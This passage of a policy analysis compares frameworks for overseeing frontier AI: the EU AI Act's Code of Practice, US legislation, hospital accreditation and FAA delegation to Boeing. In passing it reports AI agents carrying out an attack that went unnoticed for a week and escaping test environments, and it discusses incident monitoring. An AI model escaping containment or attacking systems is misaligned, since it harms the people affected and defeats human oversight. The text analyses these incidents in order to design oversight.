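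*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Trahan will soon need Republican votes less in the House. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress, so she will have to introduce her version as a new bill. In the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, Democrats will have 56 seats. They will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

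Trahan's changes may therefore help the bill pass the House but make it harder to enact. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who favours building on the strongest state protections, did not expect the president to sign one by then.

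## The European Union: binding duties and a code of practice

The European Union already has binding rules like those the FRONTIER Act would introduce. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models have had special duties since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the year in between as a grace period for working with the AI Office on compliance.

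The EU expects outside evaluators to test the models, and the AI Office judges the developer largely from unredacted documents. The EU doesn't make developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks, which Illinois will require.

### Which models the duties cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than that of catastrophic risk in the American laws, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and can include large-scale manipulation of voters.

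A model can enter the category in two ways, according to RGPD's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's text. Either its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

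That threshold may soon catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for these developers wrote in July 2025, in a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can also add a dangerous model below the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary do so.

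### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

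These duties leave a lot open. How a developer can meet them is the subject of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer that signs the Code agrees to the following steps:

1. It writes a frontier AI framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the risks from each model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to look for others.
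3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The tests must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant criminal could.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using measurable tiers of capability that it has defined itself, plus a safety margin for errors. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if they are.
5. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead and all the relevant test results. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.
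6. It reports serious incidents, and updates the Model Report if new evidence undermines its reasons for going ahead.

Under the third step, the imaginary developer Tallow would struggle to defend a biological test consisting only of 200 written questions, because a criminal could also ask the model follow-up questions. The random samples would let the AI Office see some of the questions and answers directly.

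Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is counted from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. If a developer took a week to notice an attack by its own agents, as OpenAI did, the first report might reach the AI Office 12 days after the attack. But such an attack would at least be reportable under the Code, and it may not be under the Illinois law.

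The Code is weaker on models that a developer keeps for its own use. The developer must run lighter tests on them at set points during development, but it has to submit a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. A developer could apparently use a very capable model internally for months without submitting a report.

Samwald and colleagues also describe internal assurance more specifically than the American laws do. A developer satisfies the Code's rule on responsibilities if a board committee oversees systemic risk, an executive with no product or research duties monitors it, and someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit team or its equivalent, reports to the board on whether the controls are adequate. This arrangement is close to the three lines model, but it is only one way to meet the rule, and the Code elsewhere mentions internal auditors only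 "if available".

At least every 12 months, the developer has to assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. The Code therefore covers both of the questions that are split between the Illinois audit and the IVO assessment. However, the developer answers both itself, and the AI Office is the only outsider that routinely checks the answers.

### What signing the Code does

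Developers don't have to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, those who sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the Act.

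A developer that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows an official European standard that covers those duties. A developer might prefer to use alternative means if it thinks it has a better method, but it would have to persuade the AI Office without an agreed text to point to.

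In August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, says that most of the relevant developers have signed.

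### Outside evaluators whom nobody accredits

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test each model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation in two situations.

The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must create no materially different way for the harm to happen, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already tested. But a model that was on the market before July 2025 also qualifies as the earlier model, and outsiders may never have tested it. The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in capability. An exempted model can apparently become the comparison for the next one, so small increases could add up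 to a large one that no outsider has examined.

The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to postpone the release.

This exemption is practical because good evaluators are scarce, and a strict rule could block a safe model merely because they were all busy. But it also gives developers an incentive to let their search for evaluators fail. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a public call followed by an evaluation would take about eight weeks, and a developer could save about half of that time if its search failed. The AI Office could reduce this incentive by publishing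 a list of evaluators it considers competent and expecting developers to approach them before claiming the exemption.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need. They must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code doesn't ban fees or state how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. A large consultancy could probably take a fee without becoming dependent, but a small non-profit that earned 60% of its income from the developer would probably be dependent on it.

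No official body has to accredit these evaluators, and Samwald and colleagues name none that would approve or register them. The developer therefore decides who is qualified and explains its choice in the Model Report. The AI Office can object when it reads the report, but by then the evaluation is over. California's register doesn't test auditors' competence, but officials could at least see in advance which auditors are offering their services.

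According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final rule on outside evaluation doesn't list the AI Office among the testers.

The code's terms for evaluators' work are better than its rules for choosing them. Evaluators should get adequate time and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must usually also give a number of independent evaluators free access, and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules of conduct. Developers normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such guarantee when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

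### Why a face scanner may need an approved assessor

The same Act sets stricter rules for who assesses some far less capable AI. It defines a separate category of high-risk systems by what people use them for or what product they are part of. For some of these, a notified body, a private assessor designated by a member state, must examine the system before the company can sell it.

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes how an assessor evaluates certain systems that identify people remotely, sort them by biometric traits or recognise their emotions. The assessor reviews the technical documents, the company's quality management and, where relevant, the system's capabilities and data, then issues a certificate if the system passes. This category excludes software that only confirms someone is who they claim to be.

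Assessors have been slow to get approval. Accreditation and designation are separate steps: the accreditor checks the assessor's competence, and a member state then decides whether to give it an official role. The British Standards Institution was still seeking designation in October 2026, and offered its assessment as a pilot that could help companies prepare but couldn't give them the legal certificate. DEKRA, a testing company, had received accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council in March but hadn't announced a designation.

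The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national assessment systems, which had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

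Europe's experience is a warning for the FRONTIER Act. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, at least two well-established certifiers were still waiting to assess biometric software, a much narrower product than a frontier model. If the EU had also required notified bodies to assess frontier models, developers might have had nobody to hire. Leaving evaluators unaccredited allowed testing to begin, but it would be sensible to start accrediting them now that some have a track record.

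### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can act against a developer in stages. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out when the Office may test a model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may test only if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer complied or if there may be a systemic risk to investigate. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. These experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, so Europe has an official process for selecting evaluators, but it covers only those the Commission appoints.

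| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents that show whether a developer complies | First requests in August |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, with outside experts if necessary | None reported |
| Order changes | Require a developer to reduce a risk; in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None reported; a spokesman raised the possibility in September |
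| Fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None reported |

Tallow, with $2 billion in revenue, could be fined up to $60 million in the EU but only $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Even so, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

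The scientific panel gives the AI Office expertise and can independently prompt it to act. The Commission set up the panel on 1 June 2026 with 60 experts, TNW reports. At least 80% must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, and no country may have more than three. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that presents a concrete risk across the EU, which gives the AI Office grounds to investigate. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. It isn't settled who would pay for the computing power if an investigation became as expensive as the one at OpenAI.

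The AI Office also gets information from people who work with the models. Employees and contractors can report a developer through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain. Ordinary users have a complaints tool, but Help Net Security notes that it excludes breaches of the duties for general-purpose models.

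### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or talked informally with the AI Office.

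Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The new requests showed that the AI Office now expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

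The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A request doesn't mean that the AI Office suspects a breach, but it gives the office a basis for testing a model later if the answers are insufficient.

On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models if necessary (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments would make the AI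 Office less dependent on evidence that developers choose, but only once the office has staff who can design good tests.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Code's most serious weakness is that developers set their own limits. It requires them to define and justify tiers of risk, but doesn't specify a maximum acceptable level. Two developers with equally dangerous models could set very different limits and both follow the procedure.

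In the Code's defence, nobody has yet written a good numerical limit that would suit every model and risk, and developers must explain their reasoning to the AI Office and allow a margin for error. The AI Office also sees several competitors' frameworks, so it can ask the developer with the loosest limit to explain the difference. An IVO that worked for a single developer could not easily make that comparison.

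Timing reduces the value of this review. A signatory has to finalise its framework at least two weeks before release and then has five business days to send it, so the AI Office might have only a week to read a new framework. The Model Report can arrive on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer has provided an interim report. Unlike the agency in Braithwaite's scheme, the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything, so a developer can release a model while officials are still reading about it. Requiring the full report a month before release would be safer for models that reach a new tier of risk.

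Thin staffing makes late review a bigger problem. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said constant deadlines left nobody with the job of studying what was coming next. They contrasted the Commission's hiring with that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited leading researchers by paying more and hiring faster, even though it had no regulation to enforce.

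The Commission has acted on some of this advice. It has set up the anonymous reporting channel the experts called for and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The 60 panel members also help, but they can't replace permanent staff who read every report and follow a developer from one model to the next.

Developers can reasonably complain about the workload. Each new model may require a long report, outside tests and regular updates, and the same company might have to prepare different documents for California and Illinois. For most of the 5 to 15 companies the drafters had in mind, this costs little compared with training a model. The expense would be harder to justify for a small company whose model crossed an outdated computing threshold but was well behind the frontier. The Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, and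 any developer can cover several related models in one report. Raising the threshold would help small companies more, and the AI Office's staff would have fewer reports to read.

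## Hospitals: when an accreditor stands in for the government inspector

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer with a favourable report from a licensed IVO would still need a separate auditor to check its compliance with the law. By contrast, if a federally approved private accreditor passes an American hospital, the government treats the hospital as meeting the federal minimum standard and leaves routine inspections to the accreditor. About four in five hospitals take this route, and researchers have compared their patients' results with those of hospitals that state agencies inspect.

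### How deemed status works

Hospitals can collect payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over, only if they meet health and safety rules called the Conditions of Participation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, writes these conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing an inspection by a state agency, or it can pay a private accreditor to inspect it instead. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes how the private route works:

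1. An accreditor asks CMS to approve its programme. CMS checks that its standards are at least as strict as the federal conditions, and reviews its inspection methods, its inspectors' qualifications and its finances.
2. A hospital chooses an approved accreditor and pays its fees. The accreditor's inspectors arrive unannounced, at least once every 36 months.
3. If the hospital passes, CMS grants it "deemed status", which means that it counts as meeting the federal conditions. State agencies stop inspecting it routinely, but they can still investigate complaints and recheck a sample of hospitals.
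4. If state inspectors find a serious deficiency, CMS removes the hospital's deemed status and puts it under the state agency until it has fixed the problem. A hospital that doesn't fix it in time loses its place in Medicare.

The scheme therefore uses both meanings of accreditation, because CMS approves the accreditor and the accreditor approves the hospital. In the 2021 fiscal year, 3,503 of the 4,272 hospitals in Medicare had deemed status. (These figures leave out psychiatric hospitals and the smallest rural ones, which CMS counts separately.)

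The Joint Commission, a non-profit, is by far the largest accreditor. Until July 2010 its hospital programme didn't need CMS's approval, because federal law recognised it directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how well the Joint Commission detected breaches of Medicare's rules. Its main conclusion is the title of its 2004 report, *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*.

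The third layer is each hospital's own quality programme, which the federal conditions require. Staff collect data on care, track medical errors and injuries to patients, look for the causes and try to prevent them from happening again. The hospital's governing body is responsible for the programme. Inspectors can check whether it works, so a hospital can't satisfy the conditions just by being in good order on the day of the visit.

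Hospitals have a strong reason to take this oversight seriously, because few could survive for long without Medicare patients. A frontier developer, by contrast, could keep selling its model after a damning audit in Illinois. But cutting off Medicare payments is such a severe penalty that officials may hesitate to use it, especially against the only hospital in a town.

### How the government checks the accreditor

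For many years CMS sent state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. They carried out a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings, focusing mainly on condition-level deficiencies, which are failures serious enough to substantially limit a hospital's capacity to give adequate care or to harm patients' health and safety. If the state inspectors cited one and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's inspection as a miss.

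The disparity rate is the number of inspections with a miss divided by the number of repeat inspections. In CMS's own example, state inspectors recheck 77 facilities and find that the accreditor missed a serious deficiency at 12 of them, so the rate is 12 ÷ 77, or 16%. The latest published figures for hospitals are much higher:

| | Fiscal year 2019 | October 2019 to 4 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals rechecked | 99 | 40 |
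| Hospitals where the state found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Hospitals where the accreditor had missed one | 42 | 18 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 45% |
| Misses as a share of hospitals with a serious deficiency | 88% | 95% |

CMS doesn't report the figure in the last row, which can be calculated from the other rows, but it is more revealing than the disparity rate. The disparity rate includes hospitals where there was nothing serious to miss, so an accreditor can get a low rate by inspecting good facilities. This happened with home health agencies, which care for patients in their own homes. Their disparity rate in 2019 was only 8%, compared with 42% for hospitals. But state inspectors had found serious deficiencies at just 8 of the 84 agencies they rechecked, and the accreditors had missed one at 7 of those 8, which is also 88%.

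These figures are alarming, but they probably make accreditors look worse than they are. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an accreditor that finds four of five serious deficiencies gets the same score as one that finds none. Some problems may also have arisen between the two visits. The measure also relies on the state inspectors being right, so it excludes anything only the accreditor found. CMS could learn how much of the gap is ordinary disagreement between inspectors by sending two state teams to some of the same hospitals.

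Many of the missed deficiencies concern the building, including its fire safety. In the months before the pandemic, the Joint Commission missed serious building problems at 35% of the hospitals that states rechecked, and other serious health and safety problems at 8%. A year earlier, the figures were 23% for building problems and 31% for the others. The later sample had only 26 hospitals, so changes of this size are hard to interpret.

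CMS warns that small samples may produce higher disparity rates, and illustrates this by halving the number of inspections while keeping the number of misses at 12. The example is misleading, since a random sample half the size would contain about half as many misses. Small samples make the rate less reliable, but it can come out too low as well as too high.

CMS also used to score accreditors on their paperwork, such as whether letters to hospitals contained the required information and whether inspection schedules were accurate. Accreditors averaged between 85% and 99% on these measures from 2017 to 2019, while their inspections were missing serious deficiencies at a large share of hospitals. CMS eventually acknowledged that the measures were administrative and revealed little about the quality of inspections, and it retired them. Whoever licenses AI assessors could easily make the same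 mistake, because it is much easier to score whether an assessor's reports are on time than whether its judgement is good.

The pandemic stopped the repeat inspections in March 2020, and CMS has since moved towards watching accreditors at work. It first tried this in 2018 and 2019, when state officials accompanied the accreditor's inspectors and scored their skill and knowledge, and it resumed the trial in the 2024 fiscal year. Observation spares hospitals a second inspection and avoids the problem of conditions changing between visits. However, inspectors are likely to be more careful when an official is standing next to them. An observer also goes where the accreditor goes, so both might miss a problem in the same locked storeroom. Some blind repeat inspections would therefore be worth keeping.

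### Do patients in accredited hospitals do better?

The largest recent American comparison is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018). It covered about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It compared deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The study adjusted for the patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size, ownership, teaching role and location. It also compared patients' ratings of their care.

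| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Accredited hospitals had significantly fewer medical readmissions but significantly worse ratings from patients. Their death rate for medical conditions was also lower, but not significantly so. The P value was 0.03, and Lam and colleagues had set a stricter threshold than usual, 0.0125, because they were testing several outcomes. They found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by others.

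Their conclusion that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality is slightly too strong. Their best estimate was about four fewer deaths per 1,000 medical patients, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to eight. That difference would be important if accreditation caused it, which the study neither establishes nor rules out.

The two groups of hospitals were also very different. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, points out that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of the Joint Commission hospitals. No state-inspected hospital was a major teaching hospital, and only four had 400 beds or more. Statistical adjustment works best when both groups include similar hospitals, but the state-inspected group had hardly any large ones.

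This could bias the results in either direction. Lam and colleagues expected richer hospitals to seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look more useful than it is. But large hospitals may also receive patients who are sicker than billing records show, which would have the opposite effect.

The comparison also includes no uninspected hospitals. Every hospital in the study had to meet the same federal conditions, and the only difference was who checked. This is the right comparison for judging deemed status, and the results are mildly reassuring, because patients did about as well when a private accreditor replaced the state inspector. But the results would look the same whether both kinds of inspection save many lives or neither does.

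Other studies are more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes in several countries. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study found that accreditation was harmful overall. Some of the studies that found lower mortality compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the accreditor's standards. A well-run hospital will probably do better on both compliance and mortality, even if the standards make no difference.

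To get around this problem, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* follows the same South Korean hospitals before and after they first gained accreditation in 2014. After accreditation, fewer of their heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days. Staff numbers and patient mix hadn't changed significantly, so neither explains the improvement. But treatment for both conditions might have been improving everywhere, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of accreditation. A second Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, found somewhat lower mortality among heart attack patients at accredited hospitals, but no benefit for readmissions or length of stay.

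The most persuasive evidence that inspections affect patients comes from *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017), which covers 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. It compares patients admitted during the inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Mortality fell for patients admitted in the week of the visit, then returned to its previous level. Staff didn't know the date in advance, and each hospital was compared with itself, so differences between hospitals can't explain this result.

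Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were in the building, and some patients lived because of it. But a hospital that improves for one week every three years gains very little from inspection. An annual AI audit could have the same problem if the developer's staff follow every procedure while the auditor is there and relax afterwards. Auditors can reduce the problem by examining records from randomly chosen weeks when nobody was visiting, and embedded evaluators can reduce it further because they stay on site.

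Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditation also has so little visible effect because inspectors mainly check whether a hospital has suitable staff, policies and procedures, and pay less attention to whether its patients recover. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) did find that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission scored slightly better on recommended processes of care. However, some of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, and better process scores do not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients.

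### When the inspector also sells advice

Some accreditors sell consulting services to the hospitals they inspect. A consultant might explain the standards, review the hospital's policies, or run a mock inspection and write up the problems. Hospitals can learn a lot from this, and patients may benefit. But the accreditor then earns money from helping a hospital pass the accreditor's own inspection, and it could lose both the accreditation and consulting contracts if it gives a tough verdict.

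CMS began investigating after the *Wall Street Journal* raised the issue in September 2017. In *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), CMS says it doubts that the internal firewalls some accreditors have set up are enough. It also notes that hospitals can buy the same advice from independent consultants, who have no conflict because they don't decide whether the hospital passes.

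In February 2024 CMS proposed to ban accreditors from consulting for a hospital before its first accreditation inspection, in the 12 months before any later one, or in response to a complaint about the hospital. Since inspections can be three years apart, an accreditor could still have sold a hospital advice for about two years of every three, and would have had a reason to stay on good terms with that client during the third year. The proposal would also have required accreditors to report regularly to CMS on their consulting work. CMS could use those reports to compare disparity rates at hospitals that did and didn't buy advice, although it would need far more than 99 repeat inspections to draw firm conclusions.

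CMS issued the final rule in June 2026. According to Dinsmore's *Watching the Watchmen*, it limits certain consulting services, establishes direct observation as a way to evaluate accreditors, and requires those with unacceptable scores to publish improvement plans. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027, almost ten years after the newspaper article, so accreditors will have had a long time to build businesses around consulting. AI auditing is young enough for governments to separate inspection from advice before anyone depends on the income. The links between Anthropic and the owner of its first embedded evaluator suggest that governments shouldn't wait.

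Accreditors' standards are also changing. The Joint Commission announced a major rewrite in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It removed hundreds of requirements for hospitals and replaced the National Patient Safety Goals with new National Performance Goals. CMS (2026) says its final rule will make sure accreditors use Medicare's standards. Fewer and more uniform requirements should save hospitals time and make it easier to compare an accreditor's findings with a state agency's. But an accreditor's extra requirements were one of the few reasons to expect accredited hospitals to do better than state-inspected ones. Lam and colleagues' data are from 2014, so researchers will need to repeat the comparison under the new standards.

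### Too few catastrophes to count

Researchers can repeat it because hospitals produce many comparable outcomes. Thousands of patients have heart attacks every year, doctors diagnose them in much the same way everywhere, and it is usually clear whether a patient died within 30 days. Even so, data from 4.2 million admissions didn't settle whether accreditation saves lives.

The AI laws target catastrophes that may never have happened and that everyone hopes will stay rare. If ten developers each had a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a new law halved that risk, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the law (0.99⁵⁰) and 78% with it (0.995⁵⁰). Five years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the law worked as if it did nothing, so they would be weak evidence that it worked. A single catastrophe wouldn't prove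 that the law had failed either.

Overseers will have to rely on near misses and smaller incidents instead, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment but does no lasting damage. There are more of these, including the 80 that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general. But that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, because 80 incidents in 1,000 tests would be a much higher rate than 80 in a million. To make comparisons between developers possible, they would all need to report how much testing they did and use the same definition of an incident.

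A rising incident count can also be good news. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they recorded nothing. If a developer switches its monitors on and reports twice as many incidents, it has probably become safer. Rewarding developers for low counts would discourage them from monitoring.

An outside assessor could check the reporting the way CMS checked accreditors. The assessor might pick 50 evaluations at random and search the records for incidents without seeing what the developer had reported. If 20 of the evaluations contained a reportable incident and the developer had failed to report 8 of them, it would have missed 40%. CMS's formula would divide the 8 by all 50 evaluations and give 16%, which would make the reporting look much better than it was. Regulators would then know how far to trust the developer's other figures.

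Near misses are more informative about some catastrophic risks than others. An agent that breaks out of its test environment usually leaves records, but someone who gradually collects harmless-looking answers about viruses and then goes to a laboratory might leave nothing that a monitor would recognise as an incident. Reducing small escapes also doesn't guarantee a lower risk of a large one, which could have different causes. For risks that give little warning, overseers have to test the safeguards directly, for example by paying biologists to try to get past them.

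## Aircraft: when the manufacturer's own staff certify the design

Hospital accreditors come from outside the hospital, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, lets some of Boeing's own employees decide on its behalf whether Boeing's aircraft meet federal safety rules. An AI law could similarly let a developer's internal safety staff act on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-documented example of how such delegation can go wrong.

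### Who certifies what

An airliner needs three kinds of approval, which the travel blog View from the Wing sets out in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026):

| Certificate | What it confirms | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules | The FAA |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft to that design | The FAA issues the original |
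| Airworthiness certificate | A particular finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | The FAA, or the manufacturer's staff if the FAA lets them |

Before a design gets a type certificate, the manufacturer's engineers have to show through analyses, ground tests and flights that it complies. Somebody acting for the government then has to find that this evidence is good enough. Congress has allowed the government to delegate such findings since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA combined its schemes for delegating to companies into one programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

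Under ODA, the company is the "holder" of the authorization, and a group of its employees, the "unit", makes the findings. The holder must give unit members enough authority to do the work and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members.

According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, the FAA itself appointed Boeing's in-house inspectors before organization designation authorization (ODA), which lets Boeing select them. Congress later restored part of the FAA's role. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* now requires the agency to approve anyone selected since January 2022 by an ODA holder that designs aircraft.

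Boeing pays the unit's members, but when they do delegated work, they answer to the FAA and the law treats them as separate from the company. As the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*, the FAA reviews the unit's evidence and issues a type certificate only if it agrees with the unit's conclusions. The FAA also decides which functions to delegate and can take them back.

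### How Boeing described MCAS

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sit in a different position on the wing, which makes the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

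On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading triggered MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

The fullest official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It draws on 18 months of work and about 600,000 pages of records, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA.

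The committee said Boeing should have classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. In June 2013, Boeing employees instead agreed to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

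### What the FAA didn't hear

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

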